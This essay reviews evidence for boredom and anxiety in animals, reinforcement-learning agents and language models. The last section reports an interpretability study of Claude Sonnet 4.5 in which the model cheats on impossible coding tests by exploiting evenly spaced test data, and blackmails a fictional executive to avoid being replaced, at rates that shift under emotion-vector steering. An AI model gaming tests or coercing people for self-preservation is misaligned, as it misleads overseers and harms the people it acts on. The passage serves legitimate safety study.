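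The mink from plain cages touched all three kinds of thing sooner (p = 0.003). They also spent longer looking at and touching them, although when Meagher and Mason examined each kind separately, this difference was clear only for the neutral ones. They ate more treats too, but that result was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Fear and hunger don't explain these differences, since both groups showed similar signs of fear and ate similar amounts of their ordinary food.

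This pattern fits boredom much better than apathy or depression, and it matches the human desire to do something else with nothing particular in mind. A mink that hurries towards a puff of air resembles the people who gave themselves electric shocks when left alone to think.

However, some of the unpleasant things may not have been very unpleasant. Mink spent an average of three minutes out of five in contact with the bobcat urine, longer than with any neutral object, and it frightened hardly any of them. Another explanation is that mink that regularly got new toys had become used to novelty. On the set-point account, having had enough novelty is much the same as not being bored. On Agrawal's account, a mink that knows everything in its cage has more to learn from a maraca than from anything familiar. The experiment can't distinguish these two accounts, but on both, the mink's interest is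 a sign of boredom.

In this experiment, pacing in the cage, which many people take as a sign of boredom, was weakly linked to less interest in some of the things the mink were offered. *Bestial boredom* (Burn, 2017), a review of the evidence on animals, reports that a replication by Meagher, Campbell and Mason found no link between pacing and interest.

### Rats, pigs and a parrot

Burn also describes older experiments in which monotony made animals seek things they would normally avoid. Rats usually avoid bright light, but the longer experimenters kept them in darkness, the more they pressed a lever for bright flashes. After three days of eating only their favourite food, rats chose a food they liked less, even one they had learned to associate with sickness. This choice is hard to explain with a model based on useful information, unless the rats expected that food to have become safe.

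Alex, an African grey parrot famous for naming colours and quantities, sometimes stared at the ceiling, gave nonsensical answers and asked to return to his cage. His trainer saw this most often when tasks were repetitive or easier than the ones before. The effect of earlier tasks fits the accounts in which past experience determines how much engagement or progress an individual needs. But Alex was only one bird, and he may have been tired or just wanted to go back to his cage.

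Evidence from other animals is often ambiguous. Pigs that spent five months in barren pens behaved in less varied ways than pigs with material to manipulate, but this could reflect either boredom or apathy. *Bored at home?*, a systematic review of studies of laboratory rats and mice, found no clear effect of better housing on novelty seeking. Many of those studies used mazes or open spaces, where an animal might stay put because it was afraid or because it had little interest in novelty. Evidence on whether and how animals experience boredom was still scarce in 2024, according to *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs*.

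Burn suggests testing whether time seems to pass more slowly for animals when they are bored. A starling can learn to peck a key for a reward that is due after a fixed interval. If monotony makes time seem longer, a bored starling should start pecking too soon. This would test for a feature of human boredom that measuring interest in new objects misses. She thinks researchers should first check that the test works in people, who can say when they are bored.

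Some insects also seem to seek stimulation for its own sake. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) describes bumblebees that repeatedly rolled wooden balls without gaining food or a mate, and fruit flies that kept climbing onto a rotating platform. Neither experiment tested for boredom. It would be better evidence of boredom if bees from bare boxes rolled balls more than bees from varied surroundings.

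### Anxious crayfish

The best-known evidence of anxiety in an invertebrate comes from Fossat, Bacqué-Cazenave and colleagues (2014), in *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin*. They put crayfish in an underwater, plus-shaped maze with two dark arms and two lit ones. Over ten minutes, 55 unstressed crayfish spent 43% of their time in the dark arms, about 36% in the lit ones, and the rest in the middle.

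Other crayfish first received repeated electric shocks, usually for half an hour. In the maze, they either rarely entered the lit arms or left them quickly, although they had never been shocked there. This avoidance lasted at least 30 minutes and faded within 90. Unlike a simple reflex, it outlasted the shocks and carried over to a new place, as anxiety does.

Stressed crayfish also had more serotonin, a chemical messenger, in their brains. Injecting serotonin into unstressed crayfish made them avoid light. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug that relieves anxiety in people, stopped the avoidance whether shocks or serotonin had caused it. The drug had no significant effect on how unstressed crayfish moved or how long they spent in the light, so it didn't work just by making them livelier. Some groups in the study had fewer than ten animals.

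Later studies support the main result. Harassment by other crayfish has a similar effect to shocks, according to *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish*. *Metabolomics Reveal Key Metabolic Pathway Responses to Anxiety State Regulated by Serotonin* reports that serotonin made the larvae of a swimming crab spend less time in the open centre of a test area. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* mentions evidence that such caution helps amphipods, a group of small crustaceans, survive near predators.

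The role of serotonin is less clear. *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness* reports an experiment on 107 shore crabs. Untreated crabs preferred the dark, but crabs given a high dose of fluoxetine (Prozac) did not. Fluoxetine makes more serotonin available between nerve cells, so the crayfish results suggest it should increase avoidance of light.

Lasting watchfulness also fits the formal models of anxiety, but even a modified smoke detector could display it. The experiments don't show that the crayfish *expects* harm in the lit arms, so they don't establish apprehension in Sloman's sense.

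### Pessimistic bees

Judgement-bias experiments come closer to testing for expectations. A bee that expects sugar extends its tongue. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) taught bees that one blend of two odours came with sugar and another with either bitter quinine or weaker sugar. They then shook about half of the bees for a minute, to imitate a predator breaking into the hive, and tested the bees' responses to both blends and three intermediate ones.

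The 78 shaken bees responded to the sugar blend as often as the 69 undisturbed ones, but the shaken bees' responses fell more steeply as the blends became more like the one with the worse outcome (p = 0.005). Other shaken bees had less serotonin, dopamine and octopamine in their blood. Bateson and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to treat the same bias as proof of anxiety in a dog and reject it in a bee, though they don't claim that bees have feelings.

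One objection is that the shaken bees may have been more alert and so better able to distinguish the odours. Shaking most affected their responses to the blend that predicted the worse outcome, although they had already learned what that blend meant. Schlüns and colleagues later found a similar effect with the same method, but the same objection applies. In tests where an animal can only respond or hold back, it may also hold back because it is less motivated.

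Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, designed a test to deal with both objections and registered their analysis in advance. They taught 48 bumblebees that one colour on a screen meant strong sugar solution in one chamber and another colour meant weaker solution in a second. Before each test, the researchers shook 16 of the bees and briefly trapped another 16. They then showed the bees the two colours and three in between. Every bee had to choose a chamber, so a lack of motivation would not look like pessimism.

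Stressed bees were less likely to choose the chamber associated with strong sugar. At the middle colour, the fitted model gives the probability of choosing it as about 66% for an undisturbed bee, 31% for a shaken bee and 36% for a trapped bee. All the bees chose correctly when they saw the two colours they had learned, so the difference is unlikely to be explained by stressed bees telling colours apart better. In a separate test, stressed bees drank as fast as the others.

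This is much better evidence of pessimism, but the effect is surprisingly large. Procenko and colleagues estimate that the shaken bees chose as if the chance of strong sugar were only 6%, or 18% if stress had made both solutions equally attractive. The experimenter also knew which bees had been stressed.

It is also unclear whether the state is anxiety. The bumblebees expected a smaller reward but faced no threat in the test, so low mood would explain their behavior just as well. The honeybees' bias was similar whether the worse outcome was quinine or weak sugar. These experiments and the crayfish results suggest that stress can put an invertebrate into a lasting negative state, but not that the state is the same in bees and crayfish.

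### One origin or many?

If boredom and anxiety are defined by their functions, the animal studies are strong evidence against the claim that only humans have them. Kierkegaard and Heidegger could reply that a mink interested in a maraca or a crayfish retreating into the dark isn't reflecting on its own existence. The studies don't show that uncertainty and limited time are enough to produce boredom and anxiety, because these animals also have bodies to protect, nervous systems that use many of the same chemicals as ours, and ancestors in common with us.

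People, rats and mink may all get bored because they inherited boredom from one early mammal, so the number of species that get bored matters less as evidence than the number of times boredom evolved. If anxiety had evolved separately in several distant lineages, it would look more like a solution that agents tend to reach when they face uncertainty and limited resources, as the general-intelligence view suggests.

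People and crayfish last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago. Anxiety could have evolved separately in each since then, or that ancestor might already have had a simple form of it. Fossat and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because a human anti-anxiety drug works on crayfish. The drug's effect makes it more plausible that crayfish and people have the same state, but it also makes a single origin more likely. An animal whose anxiety had the same function but a different mechanism would be stronger evidence for the general-intelligence view.

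Shared chemistry doesn't rule out separate origins, because evolution can use old chemicals in new circuits. Even among insects, reward signals depend mainly on octopamine in honeybees but on dopamine in fruit flies. Baciadonna and colleagues warn against assuming that similar chemicals imply the same emotion. They think parts of the insect brain may do a similar job to the amygdala without sharing its origin.

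Cuttlefish are a promising case because they and their relatives evolved large brains separately from vertebrates. In *Stress produces negative judgement bias in cuttlefish*, Giancola-Detmering and Crook (2024) kept some cuttlefish in impoverished tanks for six days and simulated capture with a net. These animals were slower than unstressed ones to approach ambiguous cues, which may indicate pessimism but could also reflect lower motivation. To find out whether this pessimism evolved separately, researchers would need to test simpler molluscs, such as snails. If snails had it too, cuttlefish probably inherited it from an ancestor the two groups share.

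Burn proposes studying boredom by comparing many species while allowing for how closely they are related. She expects boredom to be most common in generalists, which eat many foods and live in varied places. A giant panda may not find it tedious to eat bamboo all day. If boredom had evolved repeatedly in generalists, that would link it to the variety of problems an animal has to solve, which is close to what the general-intelligence view claims. But even many separate origins couldn't show that intelligence alone is enough to produce boredom, because every one of those species would still be a product of natural selection with a body to keep alive.

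### Does anxiety require intelligence?

If crab larvae and fruit flies can be anxious, anxiety doesn't require general intelligence. Stressed flies keep close to walls, and Baciadonna and colleagues cite evidence that diazepam, a drug used to treat anxiety in humans, reduces this behavior. They also attribute rudimentary forms of arousal and valence to single-celled organisms.

These findings are consistent with the general-intelligence view, which allows simpler agents to be anxious too. The argument from scarcity predicts that some would be, because a crayfish also has limited time, knowledge and nerve cells. But scarcity and danger would then be enough to explain its anxiety, without intelligence.

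Intelligence might even make such an alarm less necessary. A crayfish may have to stay out of the light for an hour because it cannot work out whether the danger has passed, whereas a cleverer animal could investigate. Sloman's remarks on crude alarms also suggest this. People are still anxious, but they may have inherited their alarms from much simpler ancestors, so their anxiety doesn't show that an intelligence without that inheritance would need an alarm.

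## Artificial agents built with and without such states

Engineers can build simple intelligences that have no animal ancestors. They can also remove one state from an agent and leave everything else alone, which is very hard to do with an animal. If removing boredom makes an agent worse at its task, boredom was useful to it, though some unemotional method might have worked as well. If an engineer wrote boredom into the program, its presence shows only that a machine can have it. Boredom that appeared without anyone planning it would be better evidence that intelligence tends to produce such states.

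### Rewarding what an agent learns

Around 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built some of the first programs with a state called boredom. His agents have a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and a controller, which chooses the actions. The controller receives any reward for its task plus an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent generates itself.

In the first version, the intrinsic reward was the world model's prediction error, so the controller sought out situations that the model predicted badly. As the model improved, the reward shrank and the controller moved on. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, points out that if part of the world is random, the controller will concentrate on that part, because the model never learns to predict it. His second version therefore rewards the decrease in expected error.

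Suppose an agent can watch a pattern it can learn, a pattern it has already mastered, or pure noise. Its error on the learnable pattern starts at 8 and halves with each viewing. Its error on the noise averages 5, no matter how often it watches.

| Viewing | Learnable pattern: error | Learnable pattern: fall | Mastered pattern: error | Mastered pattern: fall | Noise: average error | Noise: average fall |
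| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for the size of its error will watch the learnable pattern once, then switch to the noise and stay there, because the error is now 4 for the pattern and still 5 for the noise. An agent rewarded for reducing its error gains nothing from the noise, so it keeps watching the pattern. It can earn at most 8 from the pattern, because the error starts at 8 and cannot drop below zero. It will therefore eventually lose interest in anything it can learn, and sooner if something else offers faster progress.

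On any single viewing, the error on the noise might drop from 7 to 3, which looks like progress. To correct for this, Schmidhuber's agent has a separate module that slowly learns the usual size of the error, so chance gains and losses roughly cancel out.

Schmidhuber tested the second version in a world of 100 states that behaved partly at random. Its error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than that of an agent that explored at random. So curiosity helped, but random exploration is a weak baseline. Schmidhuber mentions a simple method by Richard Sutton that decides whether to repeat an experiment by how long ago the agent last tried it, but he doesn't report a comparison with it.

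Boredom in this agent is the absence of a reward, with nothing unpleasant about it. It also doesn't quite match human boredom. The agent gets no reward from a mastered pattern or from pure noise, whereas the Princeton students found copying a displayed number more boring than guessing a random one.

### The noisy television

In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues used a virtual maze to demonstrate the flaw in rewarding an agent for raw prediction error. They added a television and let the agent change the channel. The agent then learned to reach its goal much more slowly, because every new picture was a surprise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

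Burda and colleagues also let agents play video games with no reward except prediction error. Many made progress anyway, since doing well in a game often leads to new scenes. They also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the opening scenes, which they could already predict. Nobody had programmed this caution, so it is a case of one motive emerging from another. However, it resembles anxiety only in its effects, because the same agents would have tried to die if dying had led somewhere new.

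*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes reliable exploration despite distractions like the noisy TV as an open problem, and proposes another reward for learning progress. It draws on a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people track their own progress as they explore. Schmidhuber had much the same idea of rewarding progress in 1991, but progress is harder to measure in a rich visual world, where an agent may improve so slowly at first that a learnable scene looks like noise.

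*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds four ingredients in the traditional computational accounts of curiosity. The agent has a model that makes predictions, updates the model from what is happening now, earns a reward when the model improves, and chooses its actions to earn that reward. These requirements are much stricter than exploring when it is useful. The fishing agent that returns to the far lake every tenth day does not meet them, and neither does any program that just adds a bonus to options it has seldom tried.

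### Agents with a separate boredom mechanism

In Schmidhuber's design, boredom is the absence of curiosity. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, instead gave their agents a separate mechanism for boredom, which uses two models. One predicts the result of each action, and the other predicts what will happen without knowing which action the agent has chosen. They compare the first model to a child throwing a ball and the second to a dog learning to anticipate the throws. Actions become boring as the second model gets better at anticipating them. The agent is rewarded whenever that model's predictions improve, so it has to keep finding new actions.

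For example, suppose the child is certain that a throw will land on the left, while the dog gives this a 10% chance. The gap between them is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. If the dog then raises its estimate to 20%, the gap falls to about 2.3 bits and the agent earns a reward of 1. Later throws to the left earn less and less.

Yu and colleagues argue that an agent without the second model would keep seeking the same few informative outcomes, because it would have no record of having seen them before. In their tests, agents with boredom consistently learned better models of their surroundings than agents that were only curious or that explored in other ways. This is good evidence that removing a boredom-like mechanism can harm learning.

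The mechanism was put in by hand, though, and the agents' only task was to learn about their world. Calling the same quantity "familiarity" would not change how the agents behaved. The experiment therefore shows that a curious agent benefits from tracking what has become familiar, which is a necessary part of boredom but much less than the whole.

### Rewards for agents that cannot plan far ahead

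Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg asked what reward a designer should give an agent. They found that rewarding exactly what the designer wants can be a mistake if the agent has limited abilities.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. It could see a worm only when it reached the worm's square, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The researchers searched through many reward signals for the one that led the bird to eat the most worms. The best signal rewarded the bird for eating and also for visiting places it had not been to recently. A bird rewarded only for eating ate far fewer worms.

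A simpler example shows why. An agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, with food ten squares away. It knows the layout but can plan only two steps ahead. If only food is rewarding, every plan looks worthless until the agent is two squares from the food, so it wanders at random until then and takes 66 steps on average to reach the food. If it also gets a small reward for entering each square it hasn't visited, moving forward always looks best, and it arrives in ten steps.

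An agent that could plan ten steps ahead would also arrive in ten steps without the extra reward, but it might have to compare up to 1,024 sequences of moves instead of four. The extra reward substitutes for planning and takes less computation. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally that an agent without such limits needs only the designer's own objective as its reward, and that a different reward helps by making up for what a limited agent can't do.

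This may be the best support that artificial agents give to the general-intelligence view. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker explores only to make paperclips, but the agent in the corridor seeks new squares for their own sake and would visit one that it knew was empty. Limits on computation can therefore make it worthwhile to value novelty in itself, which the earlier models of boredom did not show. The right amount still depends on the agent, and the one in the corridor would gain nothing from valuing novelty if it could plan better.

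The taste for novelty also came partly from the researchers, who had included it among the candidates the search chose from. In a 2015 study, Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva left more to the search. They used genetic programming, which produces new formulas by combining and altering the most successful ones, to find signals that would help agents in a range of tasks. A few signals did especially well, and they also helped in environments other than those where they had evolved. Sequeira and colleagues noticed that these signals resembled the appraisals in psychologists' theories of emotion.

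This comes closer to emergence, since the search was not designed to find emotions. But the formulas could use only quantities that the agents already tracked, such as how often they had been in a situation or how much reward they expected. A useful formula built from visit counts will probably resemble an appraisal of novelty, whatever the purpose of the search. The study also found signals that could guide learning, rather than complete states such as anxiety, which includes lasting watchfulness and holds attention. It therefore gives some reason to expect appraisals in artificial agents, but rather less reason to expect emotions.

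### Displaying an emotion

A program can display boredom without having anything that performs boredom's function. In *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, Scheutz (2004) calls programs that reproduce only the outward signs of an emotion *effect models*, and those that simulate what produces the signs *process models*. For example, an online shop's animated assistant might look surprised whenever a customer removes something from the basket, even though the program had no expectations about what the customer would do. Deleting the surprised face would change what customers think of the assistant, but not how the shop works.

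ACRES, a 1980s program based on the theories of the psychologist Nico Frijda, is harder to classify. It answered questions about a database and became "emotional" with inconsiderate users. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, by Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, lists some of its concerns in order of importance: staying alive, then receiving prompt, accurate and varied commands, then answering questions.

When a user repeatedly typed the same command, ACRES complained about the lack of variety. If the user typed quickly, it praised the speed while complaining about the monotony. In one session, after a series of slow and repetitive commands, it reported self-hatred at 89%, anger at 88% and disgust at 79%.

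Besides displaying emotions, ACRES could punish users who ignored its complaints, first by stopping them from changing the database and then by stopping them from reading it. But it had no other activity to turn to, so its boredom could not lead it to do something else, as boredom usually does for people. It also had almost no memory, so it could be furious at one moment and delighted at the next. The only difference between its emotional and unemotional concerns was that the programmers had ranked the emotional ones above an arbitrary level of importance.

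The programmers built ACRES's desire for variety in by hand. Moffat and colleagues don't compare it with a version that lacked this desire, and say only that its messages seemed to make people type faster. A database that answered repeated questions without complaint would probably have suited most users better.

Moffat and colleagues propose a better way to separate emotions from other motives. An agent with a need first tries its usual response. An emotion arises only if that response fails or seems likely to fail, and it then mobilises the whole system to deal with the problem. Hunger, for example, makes an animal look for food, and if it finds none, it may become angry and later despair. This agrees with Simon's prediction that practice makes interruptions rarer, and it implies that an agent whose routines always worked would have no emotions. Moffat and colleagues add that an agent must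 be able to predict the future to have emotions such as hope and fear. ACRES could plan its own replies but could not anticipate what a user would do.

### Angry foragers

Scheutz also proposes testing whether an emotion is useful by defining the emotional state precisely, building agents with and without it, and running both kinds through many variations of a task. Researchers should then compare performance relative to the computation used, because an emotional agent might do no better than its rival but need far less computation.

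He demonstrates the method with anger, though it would work equally well for anxiety or boredom. Simulated animals searched for food and water among competitors. In the angry ones, contact with another animal fed a signal that changed as follows:

rate of change of anger = anger × (G × contact − D)

G is how strongly contact raises anger, and D is how quickly anger fades. With G at 2 and D at 1, anger grows while the contact signal is above 0.5 and fades when it is below. The angrier the animal, the more likely it was to fight. This is a process model because the anger outlasts the contact and changes later behaviour, much as crayfish keep avoiding light after the shocks end.

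Scheutz counted how many animals were still alive after 10,000 cycles, averaged over 40 runs. At the best settings, more of the angry animals survived, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p < 0.09), and picking the best of many settings makes a lucky result more likely. The rivals had no anger mechanism, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed, moderate readiness to fight would have done as well.

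Scheutz also summarises earlier experiments in which simple emotional control did much better than elaborate planning in several foraging and survival tasks, once he counted the resources that planning used. This supports the argument that agents with limited resources benefit from quick, rough signals. But a quick, rough rule that nobody would call emotional might also beat elaborate planning.

In other experiments, states like fear and aggression were likely to evolve where agents competed. These experiments are better evidence of emergence because evolution favoured the states. They also fit the evolved-animal view, because simulated agents that compete, reproduce and die have a history of selection.

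### Hope and fear in a fighter plane

NARS, Wang's reasoning system, offers a more direct test of the argument from scarcity. Li gave it versions of hope, disappointment, fear, anxiety, relief and sadness, and tested it on a game where it flies a plane along the bottom of the screen and shoots at enemies coming from the top. NARS begins with 200 random actions and has to learn for itself which ones lead to a hit.

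Most of the emotions in this design don't choose an action. They change how likely NARS is to think about a goal. Gros describes human fear in a similar way, as directing thought to a danger more than causing flight. In NARS, fear arises when the system wants something but expects it not to happen, or expects something it doesn't want. It then raises the priority of the goal under threat:

new priority = 1 − (1 − P) × (1 − E) × (1 − C) × (1 − T)

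All the quantities lie between 0 and 1. P is the old priority, E is how much NARS desires the goal, C is the conflict between what it wants and what it expects, and T reflects the timing of the expected event. (Li describes this operation as an "or". The formula that he prints for hope lacks the opening "1 −", without which hope would usually *lower* the priority.)

Suppose that P is 0.3, E is 0.8, C is 0.5 and T is 0.2. The new priority is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.94. If C, the conflict, is only 0.1, the priority still rises to 0.90. Mild fear therefore raises the priority almost as much as strong fear when the goal is important, which is a weakness if the purpose is to divide attention sensibly.

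In some tests, NARS wrongly learned that moving left would destroy enemies on the right, so its plane got stuck at the left edge. Each time an expected hit didn't happen, disappointment counted as evidence against the belief, until a better one replaced it. This is useful, but most learning programs correct their failed predictions, and few people would call them disappointed.

After the training, Li stopped reminding NARS of its goal. In a 200-second test, NARS scored better with emotions than without them and considered the goal at least twice as often. Without emotions, it usually failed to act on its own initiative, so it could not discover its mistakes, and the plane stayed in one place for a long time.

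The emotions also caused trouble when they were too strong. If NARS first learned to move the wrong way, a very high priority for the goal made it repeat the mistake so persistently that the plane stayed at the edge of the screen, even when it was given outside instructions to move back. Li therefore let emotions act on the goal only when its priority had fallen below a certain level, although he isn't sure this is the right solution.

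Xu (2021) used a simpler method with the same game in *NARS-FighterPlane*. Xu, who created the game, had it repeat the goal to NARS at regular intervals. NARS did badly at first but eventually hit almost every enemy. Xu describes no emotion module, though NARS already had a measure of satisfaction.

The two tests are not fully comparable, because Xu's plane fired automatically while Li's NARS had to decide when to fire. When Xu also left the firing to NARS, some runs went very well and in others it hardly learned. Still, Xu's success suggests that hope and fear mainly served as reminders in Li's test, and that a timer could have done the same. Li values that the reminder came from inside the system, but a programmer could put a timer inside it too. The game had only one goal, and emotions would be more useful to an agent with several competing goals, since a simple timer can't indicate which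 of them is in danger.

The tests also provide very little evidence about anxiety or boredom. In Li's design, anxiety arises when NARS can't predict what will happen and has no suitable response. It keeps NARS focused on the goal and prompts it to generate questions or smaller goals. Anxiety had no significant effect in the game, which Li considers too simple to create such situations. His list of emotions doesn't include boredom. As Wang and colleagues explain, NARS already discards tasks when their priority drops below a threshold, so a system designed for limited resources can abandon stale tasks without a dedicated emotion.

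### Capable systems that seem never bored or anxious

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing millions of games against itself, and beat leading programs at all three. It showed no sign of boredom. Its search explores by giving extra weight to moves it has examined less often, which involves no dissatisfaction with the game.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, also copes well with deadlines. It divides a limited amount of time between its moves and searches for longer when its evaluation of the position drops. A defender of the general-intelligence view might call this a simple form of anxiety, because a prediction of possible harm changes how the program uses its time. But by that definition almost any well-designed program that works to a deadline could be anxious, and the claim would lose most of its interest. On a stricter definition,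 Stockfish copes with uncertainty, a deadline and limited computation without being anxious.

The video game Montezuma's Revenge gives a similar result for curiosity. Players have to explore many rooms before they score much, and early deep-learning agents that explored by making random moves got almost nowhere. Burda and colleagues did far better in 2018 by rewarding the agent for prediction errors. They avoided the noisy-TV problem by having it predict something with no randomness in it. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues then did better still with Go-Explore, which has no curiosity reward. It keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there. Leaving out curiosity hurts performance if nothing replaces it, but in this game it was enough to keep a record of places and return to them.

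Defenders of the general-intelligence view have good grounds to reply that their view is about agents that can take on almost anything, while these examples show only that outstanding ability at particular tasks doesn't require boredom or anxiety. AlphaZero's rules never change, it works on one game at a time, and losing does it no harm. The original version of Go-Explore could reload a saved game, so even a fatal mistake had no lasting effect. By Wang's definition, none of these systems is intelligent, because their tasks are closed, and in training they had far more chances to fail than any animal has.

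The operating system of an ordinary computer is a more awkward case. It runs programs that its designers never foresaw, with limited memory and processing power, and requests can arrive at any moment. It gives each program a short turn. Many operating systems also raise the priority of programs that have waited too long, and all of them respond to interrupts. Open-ended work and scarce resources alone therefore don't make boredom or anxiety necessary. A defender of the opposite view can fairly object that an operating system learns very little, but must then explain why an agent that learns its priorities needs an emotion when one with fixed rules does not.

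Studying today's most general agents can't easily settle that question, because they learned from human text and may have acquired any such state from people. A better test would use an agent that learned without human examples and had to pursue many goals under deadlines, with some losses it could never undo. Its designers would not build in boredom or anxiety. They would give a second agent the best unemotional scheduler possible within the same computing budget, then check whether the first agent developed anything like either state during training and whether it outperformed the second.

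## Studies of language models

Large language models are the most general artificial agents so far, and they work with limited resources. A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. A long task can fill the window before the model finishes. If uncertainty and scarce resources produce boredom and anxiety in any general intelligence, these models should have something like them. But they may instead have picked up any such state from human writing.

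### Anxiety questionnaires

The simplest way to look for anxiety in a language model is to ask the model about it. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues gave twelve models a questionnaire that measures trait anxiety, varying the phrasing of the questions and the order of the answers. Only six models answered consistently enough to analyse, and those six scored about as high as people do. Prompts meant to induce anxiety raised their scores and also made their answers on a separate test more biased, for instance about race and age.

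Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues did a similar experiment with GPT-4 in 2025, using a questionnaire about present anxiety that is scored from 20 to 80. The model's average score rose from about 31 to about 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events, and fell to about 44 after it read relaxation exercises.

These scores are weak evidence of an internal state. The questionnaire that Coda-Forno and colleagues used has items on a racing heart and clammy palms, which no language model has, so any answer but "not at all" must be false. Models learn to continue text plausibly, and after a page about combat, anxious answers are a plausible continuation. Consistent answers show that a model isn't responding at random, but an actor playing an anxious man would also answer consistently. The same objection applies to *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which checks whether models'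 answers agree across several related questionnaires in Russian.

Psychologists can trust a person's score more than a model's because they have compared people's scores with their symptoms and behaviour in many cases. The increase in bias is better evidence than the scores because it appeared outside the questionnaire. But an anxious tone could carry over from one passage to the next without any underlying state of anxiety.

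### Emotion vectors in Claude

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes while it works instead of relying on its answers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. For each of 171 words, including "anxious" and "bored", the researchers looked for an *emotion vector*, a direction in these activations that corresponds to an emotion concept.

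The researchers first had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion word, in which a character felt the emotion but the story never named it. They then fed the stories back to the model and averaged its activations over each set, starting from the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average for all the emotions from each set's average, and removed patterns that were also common in unemotional text.

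Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (5, 3) in stories about fear and (5, 1) across all the stories. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (0, 2). The first activation is equally high in both averages, perhaps just because the text is a story, so only the second, which is higher in stories about fear, remains. Researchers can measure how strongly a new text activates this direction. They can also increase the second activation and see how the model's output changes, which they call *steering*.

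To test whether the vectors reflect more than emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues used messages that differed in little besides a number. In one, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another, the user feels great and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, although the user expressed no fear at either dose.

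The vectors therefore respond to what a message implies, and a response that grows with the danger resembles the appraisal of a threat. But the danger was to the user, not to the model or its work, so these messages don't show that the model would respond in the same way to a risk of its own.

### What about boredom?

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted a "bored" vector but report no experiment on boredom. When they sorted the vectors into ten groups, "bored" shared a group with words such as "listless", "indifferent", "depressed" and "restless". Most of these words suggest apathy more than a desire to do something else, though ten groups are too few to distinguish boredom from similar states.

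The part of the study most relevant to boredom is a test of preferences. Sonnet 4.5 chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. Creating something that felt genuinely novel ranked fourth, tedious tasks such as data entry 33rd, and work that the model found "genuinely boring" 44th. These rankings are consistent with a taste for novelty, but the model chose only between descriptions and never had to do a dull task or got the chance to leave one. People usually write about boring work as something to avoid, so a model that had learned only how people talk about work would probably make similar choices. The "blissful" vector was also more active for the boring work than for most of the activities the model preferred, which would be surprising if the model strongly disliked boredom.

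### Repeated failure and a shrinking budget

Scarcity and failure activated the "desperate" vector. In one programming task, the model had to write a function that added up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function took about five times as long, so no honest solution was fast enough. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the vector was barely active during the first attempt, became more active after each failure, and peaked when the model considered cheating.

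The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so their total could be found with a simple formula instead of by adding them up. The model used the formula and passed the tests, although its function would give wrong answers for many ordinary lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector then fell.

The evidence about limited resources comes from a single coding session. When the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient, with tasks still to finish, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active. The researchers chose such examples from transcripts in which the vectors were especially active, so the session doesn't show how often a shrinking token budget has this effect. They could test this by giving the model the same task many times and varying only the number of tokens left, as they varied the dose of Tylenol.

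Other vectors became active during training tasks. "Panicked" rose when a computer interface got stuck or information was contradictory. "Unsettled" and "paranoid" rose when the model repeatedly checked an answer. In one case, it gave a "FINAL FINAL answer" and then checked it again. Such checking resembles anxious behaviour in people, but it is a strange response to a shortage of tokens because it uses more of them.

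### Strengthening and weakening the vectors

A vector might rise and fall without affecting anything. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with such vectors, in most cases by about a twentieth of the typical size of its activations. In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, who learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. This test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognised that it was being tested.

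| | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the list-adding task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks that had no honest solution, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when researchers greatly weakened the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they greatly strengthened it.

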